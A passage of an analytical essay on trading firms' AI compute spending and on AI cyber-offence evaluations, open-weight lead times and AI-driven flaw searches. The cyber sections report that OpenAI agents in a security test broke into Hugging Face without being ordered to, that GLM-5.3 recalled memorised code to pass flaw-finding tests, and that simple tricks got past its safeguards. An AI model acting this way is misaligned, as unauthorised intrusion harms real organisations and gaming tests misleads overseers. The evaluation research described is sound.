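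So firms now compete on prediction as well as speed. At the shortest timescales they still need to react first, and response times may have levelled off, since Minsky's figure for 2026 is close to Eurex's for 2018. Over seconds and minutes, the advantage goes to the firm that predicts best in the time available. More capable AI helps there, but it has to be small and fast enough to answer before the opportunity passes, which favours specialised models over frontier ones.

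### Rules that would remove the prize

If the rules of continuous trading create the reward for speed, changing them could remove it. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect orders between auctions and execute them together at a single price. A firm that gets news 100 microseconds before its rivals would benefit only if the news came just before an auction, about 0.1% of the time. Even then, it would have to outbid any other fast firm that had seen the news. In the SPY example, this bidding would push the price from $112 towards $112.25, so the market maker would get close to what the shares were worth.

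A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange briefly delays incoming messages. Delaying them all equally would leave their order unchanged, so a speed bump prevents sniping only if it exempts some messages, such as cancellations. Five exchanges, including IEX, the Chicago Stock Exchange and the London Metal Exchange, proposed versions between 2015 and 2019, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad consensus on what regulators should do.

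The evidence for batch auctions is mostly indirect. All 13 US stock exchanges still used continuous trading in early 2019 (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019, *Will the Market Fix the Market?*). The 17% saving is inferred from the cost of races in London's continuous market, and the saving in a trial might be larger or smaller. Economists also don't know how long the interval between auctions should be. A longer interval further weakens the advantage of speed but keeps investors waiting.

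Some economists dispute that the race is mostly waste. *Do High Frequency Traders Need to Be Regulated?* describes Jovanovic and Menkveld's argument that fast traders are more willing to offer trades because they can update their quotes before others exploit them. In the model of *Trading Speed Competition*, firms that post quotes and firms that take them both invest in watching the market more closely. Each side's speed makes the other's trades more likely to succeed, and under common assumptions this benefit mostly outweighs the waste from the arms race. Speed can be useful in both accounts, but a market maker who needs it mainly to escape snipers would need less of it in a batch auction.

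Exchanges have a financial incentive to keep the race going. *Viewpoint*, a 2023 talk by Budish, puts US stock exchanges' trading fees at about $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade, or $200 million on a trillion shares a year. They earn more than $1 billion a year from selling speed, such as fast data feeds and space beside their computers.

If only one exchange switched to batch auctions, it would attract traders and make a profit, according to a model by Budish, Lee and Shim. But its rivals could copy it, and competition would then push trading fees back to almost nothing and nobody would pay for speed. Exchanges can foresee this, so they may all prefer to keep the current rules. The few firms that win most races also have billions of dollars a year at stake, while each ordinary investor loses too little to notice. Budish thinks a regulator might not have to impose batch auctions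 on every exchange if it gave one enough encouragement to go first.

Firms would still compete to predict prices under batch auctions, and more capable models might become more valuable. A model that needs ten milliseconds to produce a forecast is far too slow for a race that firms win by microseconds, but a firm could easily use it in an auction held every tenth of a second.

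## Trading firms' purchases of computing power, 2024 to 2026

Some firms that compete on prediction now spend heavily on AI chips. In April 2026, Jane Street committed about $6 billion to rent chips from the cloud company CoreWeave and bought $1 billion of its shares at $109 each, according to CoreWeave (2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that Jane Street would also pay Crusoe, a data-centre company, roughly $13 billion over five years. Neither company had confirmed the figure, according to The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe*.

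Jane Street also has its own graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Its *A look inside our newest data center* describes a site in Texas with 4,032 GPUs, a small part of the "tens of thousands" that the firm advertises to recruits. The firm expects to have hundreds of thousands soon and wants another 100 to 200 megawatts of capacity in a data centre of its own, according to BeBeez's *Quant trading firm Jane Street plans data center* (2026).

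Hudson River Trading (HRT) became a CoreWeave customer in March 2026 (Faridi, 2026, *Hudson River Trading Expands Partnership With CoreWeave For Advanced AI Infrastructure*). By August it had signed a much bigger contract, which CoreWeave's *Hudson River Trading to Build Next-Gen Research Platform* (2026) calls a multi-billion-dollar deal without giving an exact price. HRT has also built a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain.

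For other firms, almost the only evidence is their own publicity. McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* reports that XTX Markets claims more than 25,000 GPUs, up from 20,000 in 2024. Citadel Securities, which apparently has no data centres of its own, signed a major cloud deal with Google in 2024 and has since greatly increased its use of Google's AI chips. The firm told Bloomberg that these chips are four times as powerful as GPUs and 30% cheaper, but GPUs vary so much that the comparison means little unless we know which ones it meant.

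Jane Street is in enough of a hurry for computing power that it may leave some of the GPUs it uses for training without backup generators, because that can get them running six months sooner. It also can't get enough electricity at one site for all its GPUs. Both details come from *Jane Street on GPUs, Trading, and Hiring*, the blogger songkwwwwwww's summary of an interview that Minsky and a colleague gave in May 2026.

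### What the chips do

Most of this computing power goes into training the firms' own models. Traders used to choose signals themselves, such as an imbalance between buy and sell orders, and put them into fairly simple formulas. HRT now trains large neural networks to find patterns in the raw record of quotes and trades. Iain Dunning, its head of AI, described the change on the podcast Odd Lots, according to Spoken Goods' *How Hudson River Trading Actually Uses AI* (2025). The training now resembles that of a language model, with market events in place of words. Khoury's *Foundation Models for Automated Trading* puts HRT's data at the equivalent of trillions of tokens.

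The resulting forecasts are only slightly better than guesses. Dunning gave the example of a model that predicts the direction of a price correctly 50.1% of the time. If each trade wins or loses $1, the model earns an average of 0.2 cents a trade. After 10,000 independent trades, its expected profit would be $20, but luck would typically move the result by $100 either way, so it would lose money about 42% of the time. After a million trades, its expected profit would be $2,000, give or take $1,000, and it would lose money only about 2% of the time.

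Tiny improvements are therefore worth a lot to a firm that trades often enough. Raising the model's accuracy from 50.1% to 50.2% doubles the firm's earnings before costs and, if each trade costs 0.1 cents, triples its profit. Real trades are not independent, and thousands can lose money on the same bad day, but the example shows why a firm might spend billions on models barely more accurate than its old ones.

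Minsky says much of the new chips' value is that researchers can try many model designs quickly. Kevin Lee, HRT's head of research and development, similarly hopes researchers will "try more things" and "find more interesting results" (Channel Insider, *Hudson River Trading Expands CoreWeave Partnership in Multibillion-Dollar AI Deal*, 2026). Models also have to be retrained as markets change, so firms would keep needing compute even if their model designs never improved. Jane Street does this retraining with whatever capacity is spare.

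### Accuracy against delay

The fastest strategies leave almost no time to run a model. Jane Street answers in under 100 nanoseconds by using chips whose circuits its engineers configure for a single task. The chips begin sending the reply before the incoming message has fully arrived, so the calculation has to be extremely simple. The firm can use more complex models when it has microseconds or milliseconds, and its largest ones when a decision can wait hours. It combines forecasts from all of these. Training can take place wherever there is power, but the models behind the fastest trades have to run next to the exchange.

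A simple formula shows when a slower, better model is worth using. Suppose a forecast would be worth V if the firm could act on it at once, and loses half its value every h seconds as other traders move the price. A model that takes t seconds to answer then captures

V · 2^(−t/h).

The Blockworks estimate implies a delay of about a tenth of a second for an advanced language model. The table compares a model with that delay to one that answers almost instantly.

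| Time in which the forecast loses half its value | Value left after 0.1 seconds | How much more valuable the slow model's forecast must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 0.1% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.1 seconds | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 second | 93% | 7% |
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Given these figures, Khoury's finding that language models are too slow to profit from their one-minute forecasts is surprising. A delay of a tenth of a second is a small part of a minute, so either much of the predicted move happens almost immediately or the model is slower than Blockworks assumes.

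A delay of several seconds hardly matters for trades that last hours or days, so frontier models are too slow only for the fastest trading. In slower trading, they have to compete with specialised models on the quality of their predictions.

### Who receives the money

The third premise of the argument for permanent demand is that the contest requires frontier models. Jane Street and HRT build their own models to predict prices, so they evidently don't think that task requires frontier models. Minsky says that an AI developer trains a single general model, while Jane Street trains many bespoke ones, which tend to be smaller but learn from enormous amounts of noisy data. Blockworks goes further and claims that no off-the-shelf model, not even Anthropic's Mythos, can turn years of financial data into a useful two-minute forecast. That is plausible, but Blockworks cites no test, and trading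 firms have little reason to publish one.

Most of the money trading firms spend on computing power goes to cloud companies, data-centre builders and chip designers such as Nvidia. Google is an exception among these suppliers because it also develops frontier models. It rents chips to Citadel Securities, so some of what that firm spends on its own models could help pay for Google's. Trading firms also compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for chips, electricity and staff. HRT has lost several employees to OpenAI, and former Google DeepMind scientists have joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities, according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war*.

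Frontier developers do earn some money by selling tokens to these firms. In an interview covered by eFinancialCareers' *Delirious traders spending $1k a day on AI tokens*, Dunning said that HRT's token users typically spend $100 or $200 a day and that some reach $1,000 during bursts of experimentation. If all of Jane Street's roughly 3,500 employees spent $200 every working day, the bill would come to about $175 million a year. The reported Crusoe contract averages $2.6 billion a year, almost 15 times as much. Even at $1,000 a day each, the bill would be about a third of the contract's yearly average.

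### Where trading firms do want frontier models

Token spending may not stay small. The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth* transcribes a July 2026 interview with two executives of Man Group, an asset manager that usually holds positions for days to months. The firm's token use had risen 86-fold since January, partly because AI agents could now work on longer tasks by themselves. Finance and operations staff were also using coding agents.

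Tushara Fernando, Man Group's head of data and AI, wants the latest frontier models for coding. Fernando thinks that data matters more for research into trading strategies, and that a frontier model alone "will get you nowhere". Man Group's agents read academic papers, propose why a pattern should predict returns, write the code and test it on past data. A human investment committee has approved between 15 and 20 of the resulting trading models. The executives did not say how many it rejected or how much money the approved models have made.

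A cheaper model may be better than a frontier model at reading documents. The hedge fund Bridgewater worked with the AI company Thinking Machines Lab to train a model to judge which financial documents deserve an investor's attention. Bridgewater's *Learning to replicate expert judgment in financial tasks* reports that this model beat every frontier model tested on six filtering tasks. Its average accuracy was 84.7%, against 78.2% for the next best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI*. It therefore made about 30% fewer errors than GPT-5.5.

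The trained model was built on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and cost nearly 14 times less to run than the frontier model. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* cautions that both companies had an interest in the outcome. Bridgewater also used its own investors' judgments as the right answers, so a general model could not have learned the firm's taste in advance. Such private knowledge is commercially useful, though, because a firm can train it into an open-weight model and repeat the training on a newer one when a better frontier model comes out.

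### Does trading need general intelligence?

Minsky's view of trading offers some support for the third premise. According to Blockworks, Minsky calls trading "AGI complete", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities. The price of a share or a barrel of oil can depend on almost anything, from a drought to a court ruling, so predicting it as well as possible would take all of those abilities. If so, a more capable model could always add something, and trading should never reach saturation.

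A firm only needs to be slightly better than its rivals at the trades it makes, and for many of those a narrow ability is enough. Dunning finds that raw quotes and trades are by far the most useful data for forecasting minutes or hours ahead, and that news and company filings matter more over several days. General knowledge should therefore help most in slower trading, where delay also does the least harm. HRT has been expanding into positions that last for days, so frontier models may become more useful to it than when it only traded at high frequency.

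People still supply some of this general ability. Minsky and Jane Street's head of physical engineering said human traders are better than models at handling extreme volatility, which is when a market maker can earn the most. More general AI could eventually take over that work, but a trading firm might not have to buy it from a frontier developer. Jane Street is already hiring researchers who have trained language models from scratch.

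### What the profits can't show

Jane Street took in a record $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, 11% more than JPMorgan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Some of that revenue came from rising valuations of its stakes in private companies, which did not depend on using AI to trade. The largest known gains came from Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2025, private investments added about $830 million, or 12% of trading revenue, and Anthropic accounted for most of that, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025).

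Volatile markets also raise a market maker's revenue, whatever models it uses. The CoreWeave and Crusoe contracts came after 2025, so the chips they provide can't have produced that year's record revenue. That revenue may instead have helped pay for the chips.

Even a worthwhile return on the chips would be hard for outsiders to detect, because Jane Street's revenue varies so much. The Crusoe contract would pay for itself if it added $2.6 billion a year, about 7% of the firm's 2025 revenue. But revenue more than doubled from roughly $7 billion in the third quarter of that year to $15.5 billion in the fourth.

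Butcher reports in *Data centre spending is coming for pay at hedge funds* that HRT's trading revenue and net income in the third quarter of 2026 were about the same as a year earlier, although it was spending more on data centres and computing power. This could mean that the spending hasn't paid off yet, that rivals' spending has cancelled out its benefit, or that the quarter would have been worse without it. HRT estimates that AI tokens make its staff 50% more productive, but it is estimating work done rather than profit.

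None of these firms has published a figure that isolates the return on compute. They could measure it privately by running an old model and a new one on the same live prices and comparing what each would earn. The comparison would show how much a firm would lose by not upgrading while its rivals kept doing so, but not whether the industry as a whole gains, because the firms' upgrades could cancel each other out.

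The contracts are long, but the buyers don't assume their need for chips will last. Jane Street commits to power and buildings well in advance and buys the chips separately. If it turns out to need less compute, it expects subletting the space and electricity to be much easier than getting rid of the chips.

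## Simulated network attacks and how long a lead in cyber capability lasts

Trading firms keep their results secret, so outsiders can hardly tell what a better model is worth to them. Cyber security is easier to study because government institutes run one AI model after another against the same simulated network and publish how far each one gets.

### Taking over a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines in four sections. A model starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking all of it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

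The simulated network is an easy target. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it has no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. A model that completes the simulated attack can therefore take over a small, poorly defended network once it has access, but it might fail against a company whose staff are watching for attacks.

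In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulated attack. In May, AISI reported results for a newer version in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In July, it tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Model | Reported | Attempts finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 | 16 |
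| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | not given |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The Kimi K3 result comes from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By then four closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had also finished. The two most reliable finished in six and seven out of ten attempts, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

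Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, luck alone would produce a difference as large as three successes about 37% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. This network centres on industrial equipment, and the April version had never completed it.

### How many months the lead lasts

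Lead time is the number of months between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and its appearing in models that rivals or the public can use. It is similar to the half-life of a trading signal, except that a signal's return shrinks gradually, while an attack capability stops being exclusive on the day somebody publishes a model that has it, and nobody can recall the copies.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that closed models led open-weight ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from The Last Ones, a simulated network attack in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude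 Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because there are more of them, but a long attack on a network is closer to what a real intruder does. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

Z.ai announced a much stronger model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company held back the weights for two weeks to work on safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model more than doubled its predecessor's score at developing attack code (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026).

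In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) quote that assessment in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and add Anthropic's own tests, which showed that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete working attacks by itself. Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, whose head start over the public lasted about five months.

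The research group Epoch AI estimates the gap at 6 to 7 months in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Epoch counts back from October, whereas AISI compares release dates, which would put GLM-5.3 only four to six months behind when its weights came out. Epoch's method describes the defender's position better, because the gap keeps widening until somebody releases a stronger open-weight model.

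Some of these scores may overstate the models' abilities. The testing company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source software. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model had drawn on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so it isn't clear whether the problem makes the gap between open and closed models look larger or smaller. In separate tests of multistage attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months earlier.

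The lead in general ability may now be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These figures don't measure hacking, though, and ability can spread faster in one field than in another.

### A shorter lead can be a bigger one

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast the frontier is moving. AISI tracks this by how long a task, measured in the time a human expert would need, a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, AISI had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

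AISI can't say how fast the new pace is, because its test is almost too easy for the best models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

If public models trail by L months and task length doubles every D months, the frontier can handle tasks

2^(L/D)

times as long as public models can. The last column of the table assumes a doubling time of 3 months, faster than any AISI has reported.

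| Lead time | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 5.0 times |
| 10 months | 2.4 times | 4.4 times | 10.1 times |

The advantage of having the newest model can grow even as open-weight models fall fewer months behind, because the gap in ability also depends on the pace of progress. At a constant pace, cutting the lead from 10 months to 7 narrows the gap. But a 7-month lead with a 3-month doubling time is a larger gap than a 10-month lead at the February pace.

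Cyber security therefore supports the first two premises better than trading does. Exclusive use of a capability ends within months, and a more capable model restores the lead. This holds only while frontier developers keep improving their models. If they stopped, public models would catch up in less than a year at the recent rate.

### More tokens and what they cost

Better models also gain more from extra compute. In tests by AISI and Irregular, reported in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released in November 2025 kept improving with token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

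The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. This is one argument for seeing security as a contest in spending.

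On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI doesn't know whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan, but in either case more tokens did little to make up for a weaker model.

An early estimate put the cost of one attempt by Mythos Preview at $12,500. That is $125 per million tokens, which would be right only if the model wrote every token. But an agent rereads its history at every step, and developers charge much less for text that a model reads, especially text it has read recently. AISI later priced a full attempt by Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85 (85 cents per million tokens). At five times that price, an attempt would still cost only about $425. The open-weight models were cheaper, at $46 for GLM-5.2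 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though these are advertised prices and AISI used other suppliers.

Whether the better model is worth its price depends on the task. Irregular suggests comparing cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If the only cost of failure is the tokens used, a model that takes over the network in seven of ten attempts is worth up to seven times as much per attempt as one that does so in one of ten. Reliability is worth far more if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

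But there is little reason to pay extra for tasks that both models always solve, which cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who needs only such tasks no longer benefits from a more capable model, even though attackers and defenders are still competing.

### What a defender loses by being six months behind

Suppose open-weight models gain the ability to find some kind of flaw five months after frontier models do. If a company starts using a frontier model right away and needs two months to find such flaws, repair them and install the repairs, it will finish before attackers can download a model that finds them. A company that needs nine months will be exposed for four. If both companies wait for the open-weight model, they start at the same time as the attackers and are exposed for two months and nine months.

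Access to a frontier model can save either company at most five months, the length of the lead, and the slower company would gain just as much by cutting five months from its repair time. A company with no staff to install repairs gains almost nothing from finding flaws sooner. This reasoning assumes that attackers have only public models. If an intruder has a frontier model, a defender six months behind starts later and also has a weaker tool.

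The defenders Anthropic selected used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Repairing a flaw adds to the delay and can create a new danger, because developers often publish a repair before it reaches users, and anyone who studies the change can work out what was wrong.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks let a web page steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the same approach failed on Chrome, but they think better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded.

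An attacker working from a published repair doesn't need a model as capable as the one that found the flaw. Each repair that defenders make with frontier models gives clues to people with weaker ones, so a long lead helps only if the repairs also reach users quickly. Firefox's developers could respond by shipping repairs sooner, without buying better AI.

### Whether attackers need the best models

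Attackers can choose their targets, and many networks are poorly defended. A model that takes over such a network once in ten attempts may be good enough for a criminal with a long list of them. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that open-weight models are already "extremely useful" for several kinds of attack.

The results were different for hard targets. AISI and CAISI gave models 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and asked them to build attacks. The best models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so on none. An attacker targeting well-defended software would therefore have good reason to want a frontier model.

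AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, which an ordinary customer can't do, so the results don't show whether an attacker could get a frontier model to help. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in that comparison, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. A criminal may well prefer a weaker model that complies to a stronger one that refuses, in which case frontier developers would earn nothing from the attack.

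Real incidents so far provide little evidence about which models attackers use. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. A rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, known as "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) was more nervous but still expected an expensive period of repair rather than a collapse. Disclosures are an ambiguous sign because they rise when either defenders or attackers search harder for flaws.

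In late October, the exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Lambert warns that the cryptocurrency industry is a poor place to look for new harm from AI, because hackers have been stealing from it for so long.

The clearest case of frontier AI attacking a real company came in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had ordered the attack, and the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined in. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, then several months behind the frontier, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The agents still got in, so the episode doesn't prove that an older model is enough for defense. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says the systems that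 stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

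## Searching software for flaws and whether the search can finish

A hospital would have less need to keep up with ransomware gangs if its software had no flaws. AI has made flaws so much easier to find that some developers now hope to find them all. If they did, part of the contest between attackers and defenders would end, and the fifth premise of the argument for permanent demand would be false for that part.

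### From 22 flaws to 271

Early in 2026, Mozilla worked with Anthropic to search the code of its Firefox browser for security flaws. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 flaws in Firefox 148. In April, Firefox 150 included fixes for another 271 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that one such flaw is rarely enough for an attack. Firefox runs each website in a separate process with limited powers, so an attacker usually needs a second flaw to escape that process.

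The better model explains only part of the jump. After the first search, Mozilla's engineers built their own harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. It assigned many copies of the model to different files and had them confirm each suspected flaw with a test that triggered it. With this harness, even Opus 4.6 found many previously unknown flaws. Mozilla says that switching to Mythos Preview then improved every stage of the work, but it hasn't published what each model found with the same harness and effort.

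### Four views of where the search leads

TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote the April announcement. Holley thinks defenders can win. Attackers used to have the advantage because they needed only one flaw and could pay an expert to spend months looking for it, while defenders' automated tools missed flaws an expert would notice. If machines can find whatever experts can, defenders can afford to search everything.

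According to Holley, Mythos Preview had missed no category of flaw that people can find, and it had found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Holley therefore doubts that later models will find kinds of flaw that people can't understand, since people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it, and concludes that "the defects are finite." But a model can find flaws in every category and still miss many individual flaws.

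In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Drew Breunig (2026) concluded that defenders must spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend exploiting them, much as cryptocurrency miners win by doing the most computation. The argument starts from AISI's finding that models kept making progress on a simulated network for as long as they had tokens. The value of a successful attack limits what attackers will spend, as the prize does in Tullock's model. Companies that rely on the same open-source program can share the cost of searching it, but a widely used program is also a more valuable target.

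Outspending one attacker may not be enough, however. Suppose each run of a model has a chance p of finding a particular flaw. If defenders make D runs and an attacker makes A, the chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defenders missed is

(1 − p)^D · (1 − (1 − p)^A).

If each run has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw and each side makes 100 runs, there is a 23% chance that the attacker finds the flaw and the defenders miss it. With ten such flaws, the chance that the attacker finds at least one the defenders missed is 93%. If the defenders make 300 runs, that chance is still 27%. Because the attacker needs only one flaw, the defenders have to spend several times as much as the attacker to be fairly safe.

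Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, thinks Breunig's analogy is wrong. A miner who keeps computing will eventually find an answer, but a model that keeps reading the same code eventually stops producing new ideas about it and is then limited by its intelligence. In his view, p in the formula above is zero for some flaws, so no number of runs will find them. He expects the side with better models and earlier access to them to win.

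That is the most favourable of the four views for frontier developers. The least favourable comes from Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he argues that the model matters less than the system around it, which has to choose where to look, check what the model reports and produce a repair that maintainers will accept. He prefers to run cheap models over all of the code rather than have an expensive one guess where to look, and AISLE sells such a system.

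### Can weaker models find the flaws unaided?

Fort tested small models on flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that gives an attacker complete control of a machine. Fort gave eight models the function that contained it and explained which data came from the network. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

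The other was a 27-year-old flaw in the code that OpenBSD, a related operating system, uses to track which pieces of a message have arrived. The code doesn't check where an acknowledged range begins. An attacker can choose a starting number so far out of range that an overflow makes two contradictory comparisons both come out true. The program then deletes every entry in a list and tries to add to an entry that no longer exists. Recognizing the danger requires combining all of these facts, which OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b did in one attempt. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

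These models didn't have to find the right function among hundreds of thousands of files. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* argues that they succeeded only because Fort gave them the location and hints about what to look for. Fort had acknowledged that the tests didn't involve searching whole programs. Replying to the essay, Fort called the tests toy experiments and pointed to the flaws AISLE had found in real software. But AISLE's system combines tuned open models with proprietary ones, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), so its discoveries don't show that small models are enough.

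False alarms make the missing step harder. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model still reported a flaw, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that wrongly flagged only one sound function in a hundred would still produce about 100 false alarms. Fort says the rest of the system must filter them out.

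Sanfilippo also tested models on the OpenBSD flaw and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Sanfilippo, weak models guess at a missing check or an overflow because the code resembles other flawed code, but they don't understand how the two combine. Somewhat stronger models, Sanfilippo says, report nothing because they guess less. Sanfilippo suggests that doubters try GPT-OSS-120b, the same model that Fort gave top marks for explaining the whole flaw. Testing it on the repaired OpenBSD code would help settle the matter, since a model that was only guessing would probably report the flaw again.

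### Old flaws and new ones

Holley's claim that defects are finite is about the flaws in a program today, but developers keep adding code. Suppose a program has S old flaws and each release adds n new ones. A search then finds a share f of them all, and the developers repair what it finds. That leaves (1 − f)(S + n) flaws. The number stops changing when this equals S, which happens at

S = n(1 − f)/f.

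The table uses an invented figure of 20 new flaws per release.

| Share found by each search | Flaws left after each search | Flaws found by each search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 80% | 5 | 20 |
| 95% | about 1 | 20 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

Better searches leave fewer flaws, but the number reaches zero only if a search finds every flaw or developers stop adding them. Even if developers added none, a search that finds half the remaining flaws each round would need ten rounds to reduce 500 flaws to an average of about half a flaw.

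Once the number of flaws in the software has settled, each release adds as many flaws as are repaired, so a good search and a bad one both find 20 per release. A better model finds more only temporarily. If f, the share of flaws a search finds, rises from 50% to 80%, the next search finds 32 flaws, the one after it about 22, and the number found soon returns to 20. Such a temporary increase could be starting at Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

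The formula treats all flaws as equally easy to find, but a search finds the easy ones first. Unless the model or the harness improves, f is therefore lower for the flaws that remain. Those flaws do no harm as long as attackers can't find them. But a new frontier model may be able to find some of them, and then it matters whether defenders or attackers use it first. A developer who could otherwise search only new code would therefore have a reason to search everything again with each new model.

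### What later searches found

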